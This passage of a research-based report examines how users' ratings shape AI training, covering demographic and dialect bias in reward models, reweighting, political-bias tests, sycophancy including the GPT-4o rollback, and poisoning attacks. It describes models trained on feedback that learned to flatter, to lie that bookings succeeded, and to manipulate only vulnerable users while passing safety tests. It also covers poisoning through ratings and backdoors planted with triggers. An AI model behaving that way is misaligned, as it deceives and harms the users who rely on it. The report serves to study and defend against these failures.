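2. Make a copy that differs only in the group it names or the dialect it uses.
3. Have the reward model score both versions.
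4. Average the difference over many pairs.

If the group is irrelevant to the request, the average should be close to zero. Demir and colleagues tried this on Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, with requests such as cooking instructions for a white or a Black user. They kept only answers with no racial or gender terms to swap, so the model scored an identical answer under both versions of each request.

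| Comparison | Average difference | Pairs favouring white or male | Difference for answers written for white or male requests | Difference for answers written for Black or female requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The model gave identical answers higher scores when the request mentioned a white person or a man. This general preference does no harm in GRPO, the reinforcement learning method the researchers used. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same request, so adding 0.24 to all their scores doesn't affect the comparison.

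The last two columns show a more harmful effect. Half the gap between them, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is the bonus an answer gets for matching the group it was written for. Because this bonus varies from answer to answer, it doesn't cancel out, and training teaches the model to write differently for men and women even when the request gives no reason to.

A model sometimes has good reason to answer differently for different groups. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of requests by whether the group should affect the answer. It should not in 1,737 pairs, but it should in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach was acceptable in the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date. A filter that required identical treatment in every pair would penalise correct answers to about 15% of them.

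In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested reward models trained on something closer to ordinary users' ratings, the upvotes on Reddit comments. They put a short statement of identity in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. After training on votes from a legal-advice forum, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B preferred the copy with "I am a woman." to the plain copy 98.8% of the time, and to a copy with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. The model normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time, but putting "I am a woman." in front of the worse one lowered this by 18 points.

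On Reddit, a statement like this may suggest that the writer has personal experience, which could explain why any identity beat none, but not why female identities beat male ones. When Kumar and colleagues instead trained on an Anthropic dataset of AI-written answers, the plain copy usually won, and "I am white." tended to beat "I am black."

To find the source of the bias, the researchers tested the underlying language models before training them on the Reddit votes. The models' biases differed at first, but after training nearly all favoured the same groups, so the votes were probably the main cause. The researchers then added three copies of each training example, with randomly chosen identity statements in front of the answers and the original preference unchanged. This greatly reduced the statements' influence and barely affected the model's accuracy on ordinary answers. Training with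 statements about race also reduced gender bias, though by a smaller amount.

Some biases come from the underlying model, and cleaning the ratings won't remove them. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced the difference to the original language models and found it hard to train away. Although neither preference is a prejudice against anyone, a prejudice could persist in the same way. A developer who finds one in a reward model should therefore test the underlying model too before blaming the users.

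### Changing only the dialect

The same test works for dialects. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used rules to translate 1,843 requests and their answers into African American English, and checked whether 17 reward models still chose the better answer. All 17 did worse, by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. It reversed that ranking when the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

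All 17 models also scored translated answers lower than the originals. The quality of the translations may partly explain this, since linguistics students who spoke the dialect had rated the output of one of the translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English and two showed no clear preference.

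A newer study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found mixed results. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer after each version. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and depended on the subject. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. A developer who tested only one kind of problem, or averaged them all together, could easily miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

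### Who writes and who rates

To check whether the users in a dataset resemble the people the model will serve, developers need information about those users, and open collections have little. WildChat's creators recorded each user's country, state and a scrambled internet address (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users are more technical than most, because the dataset's creators offered ChatGPT on Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models. Heavy users also make up a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

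A few IP addresses can supply much of the data. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), researchers cleaned a later version of WildChat by removing 3,099 addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of about 218 each. An address also doesn't reliably identify one person, because a family or an office may share it. LMSYS-Chat-1M draws on up to 210,000 addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), but has even less information about the people using them.

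PRISM is a collection of conversations with feedback from participants who reported nine traits about themselves, including age, education, religion and proficiency in English, according to Elle's 2025 paper. Researchers can therefore check whether older people rate answers differently, which isn't possible with WildChat. Most companies' own data probably falls between the two, with an account history and a location but no reliable record of religion or race. The people who rate answers may also differ from those who only chat. Fewer than a third of BlenderBot 3's users rated answers.

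### Reweighting the data

When a developer knows which groups are under-represented, the simplest correction is to change how much each example counts. The weight for a group is

weight = target share / observed share.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 conversations about Almaty come from visitors and 300 from residents, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. Each visitor's conversation gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and each resident's gets 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. Training multiplies each example's effect on the model by its weight. If 60% of visitors but only 10% of residents complain about taxi drivers, complaints make up 45% of the original data and 35% of the weighted data.

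The price is more random error, because the results now depend heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted examples would be as informative:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the effective size is 1,000² / 1,190, or about 840. With 950 visitors and 50 residents, each resident would get a weight of 10 and the effective size would fall to 190. One resident with unusual opinions, or one hostile user posing as a resident, would have 19 times the influence of a visitor. Reweighting also can't make 50 residents represent those who never use the chatbot. With so few residents in the sample, it is better to collect more conversations from residents.

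The formula also requires the developer to know or guess each user's group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which adds fairness requirements to the training of reward models, takes group labels from annotations or a classifier. Guessing weakens the correction. If a classifier mislabels 10% of visitors as residents and 10% of residents as visitors, the weighted data looks balanced, but actual residents make up only 42% of the total weight.

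A guess about someone's race or religion is also sensitive information that the user never chose to give. Some developers have a legal duty to examine their data for bias, but separating chats from user IDs to protect privacy makes that harder. A company that does this could ask volunteers to describe themselves and use their answers to estimate what is missing from the rest. Volunteers may not be typical, though, so this has some of the same problems as WildChat.

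Someone also has to choose the target proportions. Equal shares for visitors to Almaty and its residents may suit a travel assistant, but in a general chatbot they would give the residents far more weight than their share of the world's population. Matching the proportions to current users would carry over the effects of whatever keeps other people from using the system.

### Who decides what is prejudiced

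All these methods depend on someone's judgement of what is offensive or unfair, and people disagree. Mire and colleagues cite 2022 research by Sap and colleagues showing that raters' attitudes influence how they label hate speech. Mire and colleagues also suggest that raters who find African American English obscene may give harmless answers in that dialect lower ratings. A toxicity classifier trained on such labels can repeat the raters' biases across millions of messages.

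Reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others. Elle compared seven of them with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. For each question, the reward model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare with the share of each group that chose each answer. Some models matched people more closely overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling the models which group to represent made little difference. Elle tested older models and gathered most of the data in 2024, so the ranking may have changed.

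One response is to set a single standard and train raters to follow it. A shared model has to give some answer, and a written rule lets outsiders check whether the developer applies it consistently. A rule can also protect small groups. If nine of ten raters see nothing wrong with a joke about Kazakhs and the tenth, who is Kazakh, finds it degrading, a majority vote calls it acceptable, but a rule against demeaning people for their nationality applies however few of the raters are Kazakh.

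The opposing argument is that a single standard hides whose opinion it contains. Elle criticises training models toward one "ground truth" for an average user because this ignores real differences between users. A developer can keep the disagreement by storing all ten ratings with what is known about the raters, and training a classifier to predict how each group would react. The filter can then send the joke to a reviewer instead of counting it as 90% acceptable. This costs more, and the final decision still requires a reviewer or a rule.

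People who agree that a group deserves equal treatment may still disagree about what that means. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred answers in mainstream English even when the request was in African American English, which looks like a bias against the dialect. But the researchers also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who removed the preference without asking those speakers might give them something they didn't want.

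A workable compromise is to apply a fixed standard to differences in treatment that nobody can justify, such as worse cooking instructions for Black users, and to preserve disagreement about taste and offence. Demir and colleagues did something similar by creating a category for requests where either approach is acceptable. They also decided not to publish their scoring rules, to avoid presenting their judgements as the truth.

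### Measuring political slant

Political bias is where users' opinions are most likely to conflict, and where a developer can least afford to let the more numerous side decide. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) avoids asking which opinions are correct and looks for five faults in how ChatGPT answers:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
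- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has questions written from five political positions, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's models, grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Emotionally charged questions led to more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

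OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could be biased without exceeding the estimate. The detailed test used American questions in English, although OpenAI says early results in other regions were similar.

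The score depends on the grader as well as the definition. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models treat opposing political requests even-handedly, normally with Claude as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked. Under OpenAI's definition, such an answer might count as an unjustified refusal.

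These tests measure finished models, but a developer could apply the same criteria to training data. For example, a grader could score the political answers that users liked and flag those that amplified the user's language. Users with strong views may well reward such answers, so approval alone is a poor reason to keep them.

### Whether cleaner data makes a less prejudiced model

Removing open prejudice can leave hidden prejudice intact. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models short texts in either African American or standard English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence,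 the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see whether the feedback helped. They rated the words each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

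| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the prompt only used the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. The two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback, but GPT-3.5 clearly still had the hidden prejudice. The researchers argue that people who filter data and rate answers recognise and remove open racism, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

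*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matching tweets in two dialects on 12 traits, and found more bias when the models compared the two writers directly than when they rated each separately. A judge model that ranks users' messages against each other might have the same problem. The paper proposes fine-tuning the model to give both writers identical ratings, which adds examples of equal treatment instead of removing examples of prejudice. A model that passes this test may still treat the writers differently in an ordinary conversation.

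The problem is partly a lack of examples, since African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). What a model learns from standard English may not carry over to the dialect either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle calculated how nine models' weights would change if they trained on the same problem in each dialect. On a scale where 1 means changes in exactly the same direction, the two versions scored 0.35, while unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. Elle didn't train the models, and randomly deleting 15% of the letters had about the same effect as changing the dialect. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a correction in one dialect will teach the model the same thing as that correction in another.

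In the most direct test of clean data, Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people. The model then treated demographic groups almost equally, though its answers weren't very helpful. Reinforcement learning with the Skywork reward model made the answers more helpful but brought the bias back. The model's yes-or-no decisions about people differed more between groups, and its written answers contained more stereotypes and unnecessary remarks about race or gender.

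The researchers tried to prevent this by changing the reward. Their best method takes the answers written for a man, changes the gendered words, and scores them alongside the answers written for a woman, all as responses to the woman's request. It then does the same for the man's request. If one set consistently scores higher, training adjusts the rewards to close the gap. The model kept most of its gain in helpfulness and gave more equal answers than after ordinary reinforcement learning. But none of the four methods they tried stopped the bias from growing during training.

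## When users approve of wrong or harmful answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or bad for them. Suppose a hundred people whose phones missed the time-zone update ask for the time in Almaty. The model correctly answers 5 p.m., and they object because their phones show 6. One version of the model keeps to its answer and explains the change, while another apologises and agrees that it's 6. Many of these users will prefer the apology.

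Filters for hostile or careless users won't remove these ratings. The users are sincere, have one account each and rate other answers sensibly. They also agree with one another, which many of those filters treat as a sign of accuracy. As with the hotel owner's ten accounts, the Dawid–Skene calculation would count one shared mistake as many independent judgements. Collecting more ratings would average out random errors but not a mistake the users share.

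A fact-checking filter could catch an error such as a wrong time, but flattery often contains no factual claim to check. For example, a model might praise a user for cutting off contact with a sister.

### How approval can outweigh accuracy

Developers often add several scores together to make one reward. With only two, the reward might be

reward = (1 − *w*) × correctness + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval. Say the accurate answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, and the one that gives in to the user scores 0.2 and 0.9.

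| Weight on approval | "It's 5 p.m." | "You're right, it's 6" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The winner changes when

*w* = correctness lead / (correctness lead + approval lead),

which here is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. A developer might conclude that any weight below 0.6 is safe. But if the model that scores correctness knows little about Kazakhstan's clocks, it might give the two answers 0.55 and 0.45. The correctness lead is then only 0.1, and the wrong answer wins at any weight above 0.2. Approval therefore has the most influence on questions where the accuracy score is least certain, including those about recent changes.

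### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

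OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

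The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

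OpenAI called its account of these causes an "early assessment". The company did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect, or say how much weight the signal had. It said that it judges user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If it did so here, the trial partly measured the ratings that the new signal had trained the model to obtain, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was better.

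Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the second account, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time. But the first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, so the new signal may have been a new way of using them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well. It also promised to give hands-on testers more say, let volunteers try some models early, and weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

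### Whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people that compared answers endorsing a user's behaviour in a personal conflict with answers that did not. Participants read about someone else's conflict in one experiment and discussed one of their own with a chatbot in the other. In both, they rated the endorsing answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. People who discussed their own conflicts with the endorsing chatbot were also more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

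More flattery doesn't always earn better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a user kept pushing for another answer. It was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. About 400 people then used these versions, and a mildly flattering one, to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the flattering versions no higher than the one with no special instructions. The emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

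In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Participants found a chatbot with extra flattery less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using it than people who decided without AI.

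Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already flatter users about as much as users want. If so, training on approval would do little to make an ordinary model more flattering, but it would make it harder for a developer to make the model more candid. Users in the GPT-4o trial seemed to like a more flattering version, which doesn't fully fit this suggestion, but that version had also changed in other ways.

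In ratings collected outside experiments, the preference for flattery varies with the dataset and the type of claim. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets validated what the user had claimed. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two chatbots, people preferred the more validating answer 8.6 percentage points more often than the less validating one. The gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would greatly underestimate the problem for these claims. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compared answers, the less validating answer was preferred by 2.3 points for such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking each type of claim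 separately and reweighting the data, but they did not train a model on reweighted data.

In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. The ratings don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful answer.

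Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Removing every rating that rewarded flattery would therefore still leave a fairly sycophantic model. But these results come from particular open training recipes, and a strong reward for live users' approval could have a larger effect.

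### Learning which users to manipulate

A model that misleads only the users who reward it for doing so is harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery, which everyone could see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained such models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated ones bad, tuned the model on them with a preference method that doesn't need paired answers, and repeated the process with the updated model.

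| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | Having taken the risk, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the dangers |
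| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of the risky advice, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only some users in the therapy task vulnerable. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement, while everyone else rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and give the others sound advice. If 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but one that can tell the users apart gets all 100. The model could learn to do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, because it could use other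 differences between the two groups.

Filtering the training conversations helped less than the researchers had expected. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge model, and they tried four versions of the filter:

- asking whether the model's behaviour was harmful
- asking the same question with a set of written principles
- scoring harm from 1 to 5 and removing anything above 2
- using the harmful conversations as bad examples instead of deleting them

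These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best on every task. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed, probably because users' ratings still decided which of the remaining conversations counted as good. If users give the best ratings to the most encouraging answer that passes the filter, training moves the model toward that answer. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, and the judge often failed to recognise this as harmful.

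Williams and colleagues also mixed in publicly available safety data, which made up to 75% of the training examples in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, so the models looked safer than they were. Even without the safety data, training often left scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, including when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

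The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The researchers call the risky-advice task unrealistic because users always enjoyed the harmful choice. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), real people are less sycophantic toward a chatbot than it is toward them, while simulated users are more sycophantic than the chatbot. Real users may therefore be harder to win over, although the 2% result requires only a few who are easily won over.

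The same harmful behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have published a direct repeat on newer models. The closest study is by Sharma and colleagues, who wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into taking over a user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. They selected among these answers using a preference model (a reward model trained on people's preferences) that they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were problematic about as often as randomly chosen ones. This is better than users' raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model provided little protection. The experiment did not retrain Claude on the selected answers, so it can't show whether retraining would make the problem worse.

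### Limiting the weight on approval

The clearest test of how much weight to give approval comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot give to about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

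| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

A low weight limited the loss of helpfulness but still made the model slightly less helpful and less safe. The model visibly exploited the reward only at the higher weight, where it repeatedly said goodbye. The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. It also scored justified refusals too low, and removing examples that a safety classifier had flagged from its training data helped only marginally.

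Separate rewards kept helpfulness and safety in the total, but enough hearts could still make up for a loss in either. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a stricter rule that would reward hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score was high. The same rule could apply to accuracy. In the first example, "You're right, it's 6" had a correctness score of 0.2, so it would gain nothing from its popularity if approval counted only for answers scoring above 0.5. But the rule would fail if the correctness model had the old time and scored the wrong answer higher. Meta's trial had no separate reward for factual accuracy, so it doesn't show how much one would help.

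### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can also ask for the rating later, once the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that help people shop. The chatbot knows the features of three products, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys a product without a required feature gets a score of −1, and one who buys nothing gets 0. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

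The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings that the customers gave after a simulated purchase, once they knew whether the product met their needs. A chatbot can raise a customer's hopes by claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't change what the customer later finds out. Two hundred real people then tried both chatbots.

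| | Trained on instant ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar instant ratings, although one led to far worse purchases. The improvement is large, but the test used only ten shopping scenarios with a clear right answer, and the training relied on simulated outcomes. Chatbot providers rarely learn whether a user's purchase, phone call or apology went well.

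OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction may not prevent flattery if the company measures satisfaction by whether users return. That is easy to record, but Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a flattering model. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts were also more likely to remain active in their second week. Rewarding a model when users return could therefore encourage the same flattery as rewarding it for hearts.

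Later ratings also help only if users discover the mistake. In Anthropic's data, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs during a conversation still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. Someone who is given the wrong time in Almaty may complain after phoning an hour early, but will go on believing the answer if they never make the call.

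### Testing for flattery before release

In a basic test, the tester asks the model a question, objects to its answer and records whether the model changes it. Yang and colleagues used a version called SycEval, which distinguishes changes from right to wrong and changes from wrong to right. This distinction matters because a model should change its answer when the user is right, as the first Almaty user was. The versions of GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain tested responded to repeated objections in clearly different ways, so a test like this can detect large differences between models.

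Developers should also run such tests in the product that people use. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), most evaluations use the programming interface, and a model's sycophancy can depend on how people access it.

General tests can miss manipulation aimed at a few people. If a model misleads only the 2% of users who are vulnerable, a representative test of 500 users will include about ten of them, and their results will barely change the average. Williams and colleagues showed this difference in treatment by giving the model two requests for help that differed only in how they described the user's character. They also recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of conversations used in training, because a general benchmark may not contain the cues the model has learned to respond to.

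## Deliberate poisoning by users and the defences against it

The users who preferred "You're right, it's 6" believed what their phones showed. A hostile user might know that the answer is 5 p.m. and still want the model to tell everyone 6. On most chatbots, this person can only send messages and rate the replies, not write training examples or dictate the model's answers. Experiments on small models suggest that messages and ratings are enough to change some kinds of answer.

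### Poisoning through ratings

Preference tuning can only reward an answer that the model has given, and it has little to change if the model always gives that answer. A hostile user therefore has to word requests so that the model gives a particular false answer some of the time, then press thumbs-up when it does and thumbs-down when it doesn't. The attack succeeds if the effect carries over from these contrived conversations to other people's ordinary questions.

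Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLM Hypnosis* with Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each training set in the main tests had 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary requests. The researchers trained the model with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a form of preference tuning that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Afterwards the model either chose between a true and a false option or answered an open question.

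| Attacker's aim | False option chosen before | False option chosen after | Open answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an invented animal seem real | 5% | 51–65% | Same as before the attack |
| Spread false financial news | 34% | 81% | Same as before the attack |
| Encourage insecure code | – | 53% | 60% insecure |

For the invented animal, the attack reached 65% when the attacker's messages included the question that other users would ask, and 51% when they didn't. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so at 51% the model was no longer confident that the animal didn't exist, but didn't favour the claim that it did. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

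Adding clean data did little to weaken the effect of the false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. But the ordinary examples were general requests, and probably few of them concerned that news. The test shows that unrelated data doesn't remove the effect of a false claim, but leaves open what would happen if thousands of honest users had rated answers about the same events.

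The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the invented facts and the false news, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of its answers contained the false claim, but an attacker would hardly ever control half of a provider's data. The attack was weak because the attacker was limited to messages and ratings. When an attacker could write the training examples directly, preference tuning got the false claim into 93% of open answers.

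The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues repeated the test of invented facts with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers. They report that the model chose the false option "in 11% relative to" the original model, which could mean 11% of choices or a rise of 11 points. It made false claims in 5% of open answers. They call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but on either reading the results are far below the earlier 51–65%.

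Insecure code was the exception among the open questions. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that don't check whether the website they connect to is genuine, and the model already knew how to write them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing habit is easier than introducing a new idea. If so, the hotel owner is a more realistic threat than someone who invents an animal, because the model probably already recommends his hotel occasionally, and he only has to reward those recommendations.

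These results don't show that the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. The researchers got GPT-5 to give the false statement 43% of the time, but they didn't train it on the ratings and couldn't test the safeguards that providers keep private.

### Why the number of examples can matter more than their share

The most extensive evidence that dilution is a poor defence comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger.

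At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The medical misinformation study reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which can make an attack on a large model look harder than it is.

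The pattern held for fine-tuning, which is closer to how a provider would use chats. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

This result is easier to understand when the attack uses a trigger phrase. If nobody else uses that phrase, every training example that contains it comes from the attacker. Adding a billion clean documents gives the model no counterexamples, because none of them contain the phrase.

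*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical account for a far simpler system, a single artificial neuron. According to the paper, if π is the share of examples that are poisoned, the strength that the trigger needs is proportional to π^(−1/2) when the neuron can't learn which features of the input to respond to, and to π^(−1/4) when it can. Diluting the poison with clean data therefore still helps in this system, but much less than one might expect. If clean data cuts the poisoned share to a sixteenth of what it was, the trigger has to be four times as strong without feature learning, but only twice as strong with it.

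Souly and colleagues didn't test beliefs, which differ because honest sources contradict the attacker directly. Thousands of honest pages and users, for example, give the time in Almaty as 5 p.m. Against 1,000 true statements, 250 false ones make up 20% of the training text on the subject, while against 100,000 they make up 0.25%. That difference very likely matters. The invented animal is an intermediate case, because it is a claim about the world but nobody else has written about it.

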